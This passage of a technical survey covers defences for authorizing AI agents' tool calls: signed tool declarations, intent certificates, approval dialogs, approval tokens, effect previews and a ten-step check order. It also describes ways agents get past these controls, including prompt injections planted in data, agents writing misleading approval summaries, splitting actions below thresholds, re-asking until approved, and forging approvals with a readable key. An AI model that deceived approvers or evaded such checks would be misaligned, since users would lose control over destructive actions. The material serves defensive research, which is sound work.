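Iyer and Babu's remedy, ContractGuard, adds three checks. It accepts a declaration only if a trusted party signed it, then compares its fields with a signed reference copy, and finally compares what the tool reports when it runs with what it declared. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent called the dangerous tool:

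| Attack | No guard | Signatures | Signatures and reference copy | All three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified needs and effects, untrusted signer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trusted signer declares an authorization the tool may not grant | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool grants an undeclared authorization when it runs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A simulated attacker then tried all 256 combinations of a fixed set of falsifications on each tool. It defeated every version of the guard except the one with all three checks. The search had also exposed a gap in an earlier design, which did not catch a trusted signer deleting a tool's authorization requirement. In tests with six hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8, every model called the dangerous tool when a falsified declaration exposed it, and none did with the full guard.

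ContractGuard depends entirely on the signed reference copy. If an attacker replaces that copy, the guard will restore the attacker's values instead of the correct ones. The third check runs after the tool has acted. It can stop an undeclared effect from unlocking further tools, but if a supposedly harmless tool deletes `/srv/builds`, the host finds out only after the folders are gone.

### Who writes the record of the user's request

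The source of the number 12 in the example also matters, because the user never gave a number. If a model read the request and listed 12 folders, the host's "fact" is a model-generated signal, and the gate is comparing one model's interpretation with another's.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes intent certificates for OpenPort and acknowledges that the classifier producing them may be wrong. For that reason, a certificate can only reduce what the agent may do, so a wrong one cannot grant access beyond the agent's fixed permissions. It can still allow more than the user asked for within those permissions. If the classifier takes "old" to mean everything in `/srv/builds`, the bound becomes 40 ≤ 40 ≤ 40 and the deletion passes. The paper says explicitly that keeping the agent within the user's request depends on the certificate being faithful to that request.

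One option is to keep models away from the record. *KAIJU* (2026) requires the intent to come from the deployment's configuration, a process boundary or an authenticated caller, on the grounds that a model that set its own intent would be approving its own actions. This works well for fixed jobs, such as a nightly cleanup agent that an administrator allows to delete only from one archive directory. But nobody can configure in advance which folders a user will mean by "old".

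Another approach lets a model extract the user's intent, but only from the user's own words. The monitor in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) captures the request as the agent sends it out and keeps it in memory the agent cannot reach. A model given only user-role text then lists each file, host or address named in the request and what the user wants done with it. Ordinary code discards any target, and any permission beyond reading, that the exact words of the request do not support. This check prevents the model from adding a path the user never typed, but the model can still misread the request.

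Under that rule, "clear out the old build folders" should not authorize the agent to delete anything, because it names no path. This is safe, but users often phrase requests this way. The method also assumes that text in the user role came from the user, which is false for a subagent whose instructions another model wrote.

The same assumption can fail partway through a single conversation. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines systems that derive an agent's permissions from the latest user message. Claude Code inserts its summary of a long conversation as a user message, and so does Codex when it shortens the conversation locally. In the paper's example, a user asks about spending in March and the agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker. A system called Progent refuses the payment because a question about spending permits no transfers.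 But if the agent's summary repeats the planted instruction and replaces the question, Progent may derive the agent's permissions from the attacker's words. A host can avoid this by storing the user's original messages separately and never deriving permissions from a summary.

*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the planning model no tools. For each step, the planner submits a goal, an exact quotation from the user and a statement of scope. Code validates these, and a small trusted model compares them with the user's words and writes the tool call. In tests where the planner added work nobody had requested, this arrangement completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 of 30 for a reviewing model that was also given the user's intent. The reviewer could only refuse a whole command, whereas the trusted model could carry out the part the user had asked for.

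The remaining error in their tests is the one in the build-folder example. When the user's words are ambiguous, the planner chooses which objects they refer to. Even quoted exactly, "the old build folders" could refer to 12 folders or 40, and the trusted model cannot check the planner's choice because it is not shown the environment. Telling the trusted model to decline when unsure made no difference.

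For a request like this, only the user has the missing information. The host can list the 40 folders with their dates, taken from the disk, and let the user select which to delete. The 12 in the intent certificate would then be an external signal. The user has to answer one more question, but it is far more specific than "Allow this action?".

### Letting untrusted text supply a single value

Agents often have to take values from untrusted material. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lets a model suggest such a value, for example a file path from an error log, but treats it as untrusted until ordinary code has resolved the path, checked it against the policy and released it for one named field only. The call as a whole needs separate authorization, so a log that supplies a path cannot also cause the agent to run a tool again.

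In the build-folder example, the host could release `/srv/builds/2025-11` for the `path` field after confirming that the folder exists and lies within a directory the policy allows. The host would reject `true` for the `approved` field, whatever the model had read, because that field accepts only a reference to an approval record the host can look up. The path check does not establish that the folder is old. Santos-Grueiro leaves that to whoever writes the code that validates each value.

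Santos-Grueiro compared this with checking only the format of calls. Across 192 constructed cases, format checks let untrusted values into protected fields every time, because a planted value can be correctly formatted. The full system let none through and still admitted all the legitimate calls. In 400 more realistic coding episodes, the system executed nothing unauthorized, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the host could not parse the model's output and 61 because the change had no authorization. In the remaining 35, the agent made an authorized change that did not solve the task.

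In one adversarial test, the models chose an unauthorized value in 196 of 300 cases, and in 67 of 300 when the prompt explained the rules. The gate blocked all of these choices. But someone has to write rules for every field of every tool. An audit of the rules for 24 tools (149 fields) found 18 problems, nine of them severe. The problems included approvals that consisted of ordinary prose, which is the weakness the system is meant to remove.

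*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to whole actions. Every grant of authority records who issued it, to whom, for which targets and for how long. The issuer has to be the user, a protected policy or another trusted source, so a web page or a tool's output cannot issue authority. The authority for a single step is never wider than the authority for the task. The guard also estimates the risk of sensitive actions, and this estimate can make it stricter but cannot permit an action that no grant covers. A line in a stray file saying that the administrator approved a deletion therefore has no effect on what the guard permits.

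Qin and colleagues tested the guard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap hides attacks in add-on skills and scripts, and DTAP-150 consists of office and technical tasks that agents carry out through tool servers.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with the guard | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
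| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |

On DTAP-150, the guard lowered Sonnet's completion of ordinary tasks by 18 points while preventing attacks that rarely succeeded without it. ARGUS, a defence that checks whether trusted evidence supports a decision, was as effective as the guard on AgentTrap with the two Claude models but less effective with the two GPT models. It also blocked more ordinary work than the guard on DTAP-150, where Haiku completed 52% of tasks with ARGUS.

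Seventeen attacks on the GPT models in AgentTrap still succeeded against AIRGuard. In 11 of them, the guard failed to flag the decisive action as risky. No risk estimate can permit an action that lacks authority, so the grants in those cases were presumably too broad, leaving the risk estimate as the only check. A grant to "delete files under `/srv/builds`" would have the same weakness.

With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, Qin and colleagues also tried putting the guard's policy in the prompt without enforcing it. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 22% with no defence and 4% when the guard enforced the policy. Adding the policy to the prompt did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed.

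## Tying an approval to the action that runs

When a user clicks "approve" in the host's own dialog and the agent has no way to press the button, the click is an external signal. It can still be poor evidence that the user approved the deletion that follows. The dialog may have described the call in the model's words, and the user may have agreed to that description when the call did something else. Or the description may have been accurate, but the host then ran a different call.

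### Dialogs that the agent writes

Many coding agents ask for approval through a dialog containing a summary that the agent itself wrote. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack on these dialogs called Lies-in-the-Loop. A compromised agent writes a harmless-sounding summary for a dangerous command, or pads the dialog until the command is off the screen. The vendors who received the original report classified the attack as outside their threat models.

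The same thing can happen without an attacker. The agent might honestly summarize a call that deletes everything in `/srv/builds` as "Remove outdated build folders", but a user who approves that summary has not agreed to delete the directory's entire contents.

Digital signatures raised this problem long ago, because a signer needs to see exactly what the signature covers. Weng adapts that requirement to agents and calls it consent integrity. For an action *A*, it has four conditions:

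1. Trusted software computes the description *R*(*A*) from the action itself, not from anything the agent wrote about it.
2. *R*(*A*) includes every fact that matters for security, such as a network destination or an irreversible deletion, even if the command disguises it.
3. The user reads *R*(*A*) and answers through a channel where the agent can neither cover the dialog nor press the button.
4. No other action *A*′ runs under that approval.

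The first condition describes trusted rendering. For `delete_dir`, the host would take the tool's name and the path from the call, list the directory, and show the user the 40 folders the call would delete.

The second condition cannot be met in general, because no program can work out what every command will do. Weng therefore uses a weaker version in which the host shows what its analyzer can establish and marks the rest as uninspectable instead of presenting it as safe.

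Weng ran a prototype on a public collection of 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and it flagged 90.0% of them. It identified a specific danger in 405 commands and marked another 792 as uninspectable. The remaining 10.0% passed as harmless, all through programs on the prototype's list of trusted tools. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the tool was not on the list. A longer list would cause fewer needless warnings but let more abuse through. The prototype has no protected dialog and cannot force every action through the analyzer, so these figures cover only the analyzer.

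Narrow tools make it much easier to tie an approval to the action that runs. `delete_dir` performs one operation on one path, and the host can display both without any analysis, whereas a shell command such as `make clean` could do almost anything.

### What a trusted card changes

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026, *Approve What, Exactly?*) built a gateway called ASU that applies trusted rendering to calls with declared arguments. ASU converts each call into a standard form, Δ, which records the tool, the arguments and their types, the targets, the user and the session. It then sends the user's phone an approval card built from Δ. If the user approves, the phone signs a message containing a fingerprint of Δ. ASU then runs its own stored copy of Δ and refuses any resubmission that differs. Similarly, under European payment rules, an approval code is valid only for the amount and payee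 that the payer saw.

Two different actions must never produce the same card:

Δ ≠ Δ′ ⇒ card(Δ) ≠ card(Δ′).

The card therefore makes invisible characters visible and lists every recipient in its title. It keeps argument names in a separate section, so that one named "Verified by client" can't be mistaken for a statement by the gateway. ASU rejects arguments that the tool does not declare. If the developer of `delete_dir` declared only `path`, a call containing `approved=true` would fail before anyone saw a card.

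The Model Context Protocol's form prompts don't offer this protection, because they pass on whatever message the tool's server wrote. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the effect of the card using 15 language models as approvers. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the blind copy, and all 15 refused when they saw the trusted card instead. The researchers also replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo with false descriptions, using an approver simulated in software.

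| | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the 15 models refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the 15 models refused | 0% | 16% |
| Attacks that got past a simulated approver who checks what is shown against the task | 54% | 3% |
| Attacks that got past a simulated approver who believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% |

The test used placeholder text for message bodies, and 88 of the 103 needless refusals objected to it. Without those 88, the rate of needless refusals would be about 2%.

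The result in the last row occurs because the card still includes the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted, and this approver reads only that box. When the researchers removed the box, the attacks succeeded 5% of the time. The 15 language models made almost the same decisions with or without it. A developer who doesn't know how users read the dialog would do better to leave the agent's explanation out.

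None of these approvers was a person. The simulated approver in the third row compares the card perfectly, so 3% is a best case, and the 3% came entirely from actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval. People in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the time, even though they saw the dangerous command itself. An agent can also repeat its request until it gets an approval. With a simulated approver that sometimes misses things, this worked in 45% to 60% of trials, even with ASU's limits on the number of requests.

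Showing the card on a phone made no measurable difference compared with showing it on the agent's computer. However, no experiment let the agent tamper with that computer's display, which an agent in control of the desktop might do.

### When the host runs something else

An accurate approval card is of little use if the action can change after the user approves it. Kodathala and colleagues tried to change approved actions in eight approval mechanisms from agent toolkits. Three mechanisms prevented the change, one prevented it partly, and four ran the changed action. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when a paused agent resumes, so anyone with access to that state can change the arguments while leaving the approval in place.

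The action can also change without anyone tampering with it. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, studied this in Claude Code using ordinary tasks with no planted instructions. Wang distinguishes a grant *G*, which is what the user approved, from a candidate call *c*, which is what the agent later proposes:

*G* = (user, agent, session, tool, scope)

*c* = (agent, session, tool, arguments)

The scope can be an exact command or a pattern, such as any command that begins with `npm run test`. A call is admissible if its tool and arguments fall within the scope and it comes from the same agent and session as the grant. Wang writes this test as *D_G*(*c*). But what a call does also depends on its environment, σ, which includes installed scripts and settings. If *E*(*c*, σ) is the set of effects the call actually has and Perm_*G*(*c*) is the set the grant permits, the host should run the call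 without asking again only if

*D_G*(*c*) is true and *E*(*c*, σ) ⊆ Perm_*G*(*c*).

Suppose the user approves deleting `/srv/builds/2025-11`. A call to delete `/srv/builds/2026-11` fails the first condition. A call with the right path could still fail the second, for example if the folder contains a link to the current release and the tool deletes the link's target.

Wang describes six kinds of failure:

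- Scope: the approved command starts another program, which reaches something outside the approval.
- Argument: the command runs exactly as approved, but a local script makes it do more.
- Temporal: an approval from one session releases an action in a later session.
- Tool: the agent gets the same effect through a different tool, or a familiar command name runs an unexpected program.
- Delegation: a subagent uses an approval that the user gave to the main agent.
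- Semantic: the description the user read did not disclose what the command does.

### The commit hook

In Wang's clearest example, the user of Git, a version-control program, had approved the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`. The project had a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit. The hook added every changed file, including one with scratch notes that the user did not intend to commit.

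The notes ended up in the commit in 9 of 20 runs (45%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 66%). In eight of the nine, the model issued the approved command word for word. In the other, it appended a harmless status command, which Claude Code also allowed.

In ten of the remaining runs, the model proposed a narrower commit, such as one naming only the source file, and Claude Code rejected it because the text didn't match the approval. Requiring an exact match therefore blocked these narrower commits while allowing the command that did more than the user expected.

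A similar problem affected programs. Wang approved the use of `cat`, which displays a file, and placed another program with the same name where the system would find it first. That program changed a configuration file in all 20 runs. In one run, the model declined to change the file because it had permission only to read, but its earlier `cat` command had already changed it.

The rates come from environments that Wang built to contain these traps, so they do not show how often the failures happen in practice. They also depend on Wang's definition of what each grant permits. In the Scope test, the user had approved the project's test command, and the test script read a file that the approval did not name. Many developers would consider that part of running the tests. Claude Code failed all 20 runs, which shows that it does not check such effects, but does not show that a user would object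 to them.

### What an approval token can check

Wang also built a defence, an approval token that covers seven fields:

token = MAC(key; user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope, expiry).

Before each call, a guard recomputes this message authentication code from the call's details and blocks the call if no stored token matches. If the user approved a pattern, the arguments field holds that pattern, because no exact command existed yet.

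Wang replayed 118 recorded runs through the guard. The table also includes the replaced `cat` program, which Wang added to the study later and did not replay.

| Failure | Runs affected without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 18 of 19 | 0 |
| Temporal | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Argument (commit hook) | 9 of 20 | 8 |
| Scope | 20 of 20 | 20 |
| Semantic | 2 of 20 | 2 |
| Tool, through a different tool | 0 of 19 | 0 |
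| Tool, through a replaced program | 20 of 20 | Not replayed |

The token removed the delegation failures because the subagent's identity did not match the one in the grant. The session result is weaker evidence because Claude Code's standing rules do not record a session, so Wang gave each token an invented earlier session. The replay shows that the guard detects a mismatch, but Wang did not carry a real approval from one session to the next. A user who clicks "always allow" may also want the approval to apply in later sessions.

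The token prevented one of the nine commit-hook failures, the one with the extra status command, because the guard requires an exact match. It could not have prevented the other eight. If the same agent issues the same command in one project with the hook and another without it, all seven fields are identical and the guard returns the same result, but the command has a different effect. The hook is part of σ, which does not appear in *D_G*(*c*), so no check that reads only the call and the grant can distinguish the two cases.

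Having the host record the project's hooks when the user approves, and ask again if they change, would not have helped here because the hook was present before the approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 fixed security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the effect even though nothing had changed in the meantime. Only five involved an approval that stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed.

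Wang's prototype also kept its key in a file that the agent could open with its ordinary file-reading tool. With the key, the agent could issue its own approvals.

### Limiting and previewing effects

To enforce the second condition, the host has to look at effects. A sandbox limits them directly. If `delete_dir` runs in a process that can write only to the approved folder, a link in that folder can't cause the loss of files elsewhere. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites security companies' reports of this sort of redirection, in which the dialog showed a path inside the project but a link sent the write to another file. But a sandbox enforces only the boundaries someone has set, and the commit hook stayed inside its own project, where the agent was supposed to work.

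An effect preview could reveal what the hook does. In CAPER, a system described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the host snapshots the agent's container (an isolated file system and its programs), runs the command there, and records the effects while withholding the output from the agent. The approver then sees a report of those effects. If the approver agrees, the host keeps the result, so the command runs only once. If not, the host restores the snapshot. For the Git command, such a report could show the scratch notes entering the commit. For `delete_dir(path="/srv/builds")`, it could list all 40 folders, including the release that customers are running.

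A host cannot take back an email or a payment, so CAPER turns off outbound network access during the preview and reports attempted connections instead. Such actions still need a description built from the call. The preview also shows only what happened in that run, from that starting state. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses "stale consent" for cases where the same call would have a different effect by the time it runs. For example, if a new build finishes between the user's click and the deletion of `/srv/builds`, the user loses 41 folders after approving the loss of 40.

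*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes that the application state in advance which lasting changes an operation may make. The host then stages the operation, collects the actual changes and compares them with the permitted ones before making anything permanent. Software can therefore check whether *E*(*c*, σ) ⊆ Perm_*G*(*c*) without a person at the final step, provided somebody can write down the permitted changes and the host can observe all the actual ones.

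Such checks matter more when the tools come from unknown developers. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that most defences for general-purpose agents assume that tools work as described. A `delete_dir` tool that also uploaded the folder's contents would pass any check on its name and path.

### Approvals that are safe only one at a time

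Suppose the user approves the deletion of an old build because a backup exists. A week later, the agent asks to clear space on the backup disk, and the user approves that too, assuming the original is still in `/srv/builds`. Each request looks reasonable on its own, but carrying out both deletes every copy of the build.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorization failure. In their example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

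Their remedy tracks that history much as integrity labels do, so a new file inherits the history of everything that went into it. Before the file leaves the system, the host compares the file's history with the user's restriction and classifies the request as allowed, a violation or unknown. The dialog quotes the restriction and states the combined effect, here that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

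Hossain and colleagues tested the dialog on 80 volunteers, with 20 people for each of four designs. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the dialog showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
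| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people made the same number of mistakes with both designs. Even with the best dialog, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Unsafe requests were far more common in the study than in ordinary work.

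Software enforced the restriction better. When the host blocked every action classed as a violation or as unknown, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary runs. But the host had a nearly complete record of what the agents did, and when the researchers removed part of it, the share of ordinary runs completed fell to 76.7%.

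An agent can also stay below a limit by splitting its work. If the host asks for approval only when a deletion covers more than ten folders, an agent can delete 40 folders one at a time without triggering a request. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, splitting a payment this way worked every time unless there was a limit on the total, which stopped it every time. By default, ASU counts a user's actions over ten minutes and requires a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars.

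### The full order of checks

These checks can be combined with the earlier ones on labels, claims and identity. Santos-Grueiro uses a similar sequence for tool calls: put the call into a standard form, check the evidence for each field, check the authorization for the exact effect, use up the permission, and only then run the call.

Take `delete_dir(path="/srv/builds", risk="LOW", approved=true)` first. The host gets no further than the second step below, because the only approval came from the acting model. It therefore lists the 40 folders with their dates, and the user selects 12 of them in the host's own dialog. The agent then proposes `delete_dir(path="/srv/builds/2025-11")`, one of the 12. The host now goes through all ten steps:

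1. Fix the exact call. The host reads the call once, follows any links in the path, drops fields that the tool does not declare and stores the result. Otherwise, the gate may check one call while the tool runs another. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, compared 17 pieces of software that read or validate tool calls and found that most pairs interpreted some inputs differently. In one attack, the gate approved the cancellation of a customer's own reservation, and the tool cancelled somebody else's.

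2. Identify the issuer. The host looks for an approval from the user and ignores any that the acting model, a subagent or a reviewing model wrote. If it skips this step, `approved=true` is enough to delete the folder.

3. Verify authenticity. The host checks that the click came through its own dialog and that nobody has altered the record since. Otherwise, anyone who can write to the agent's memory can add an approval in the user's name.

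4. Confirm that the issuer may permit this action. The user needs the right to delete builds on this machine. Without this check, a colleague who has no such right could have the agent delete the folder using the agent's own access, as the customer did with the compiler at Tymshare.

5. Match the scope. The host compares the agent, session, tool and path with the approval, and compares the expected effects with what the approval permits. If it checks only that the user approved some deletion, the approval for `2025-11` would also release a call to delete all of `/srv/builds`.

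6. Check expiry and single use. Suppose a customer reports a problem and somebody restores the deleted folder. An approval that still worked would let the agent delete it again. In five toolkits that Kodathala and colleagues tested, an approval worked a second time if somebody rolled the agent's saved state back. The host should also mark the approval as used in the same operation that releases the call, so that two simultaneous calls can't both use it.

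7. Check what influenced the signal. The dates in the dialog came from the disk. If they had come from the model, the host should ask again using its own facts. Otherwise, a genuine click from the right person can release a deletion that the person would have refused.

8. Apply the strictest result. The host combines the approval with its permission rules, its own risk rating, any reviewer's verdict and the effects of earlier actions. The user's approval satisfies a rule that requires asking the user, but it does not cancel a rule that forbids deleting the current release. Without this step, one favourable signal, such as a reviewer's "safe", could override a refusal.

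9. Run the same call. The host gives the tool the stored copy from the first step, after confirming that the user has not withdrawn the approval and that the path still leads to the same folder. It is not enough to check a call and then forward the original text. In one test by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 361 of 7,412 crafted inputs led to the attacker's action when the gate did this, exactly as many as with no defence. None did when the gate passed on its own version of the call, sealed against changes on the way.

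10. Log it. The log should contain the approval, the approved call, the call that the tool received and the changes on the disk. A log that holds only the approved call will look correct even if the tool did something else. The host also needs these records for its next decision, because it can safely allow the deletion of a backup only if it knows whether the original still exists.
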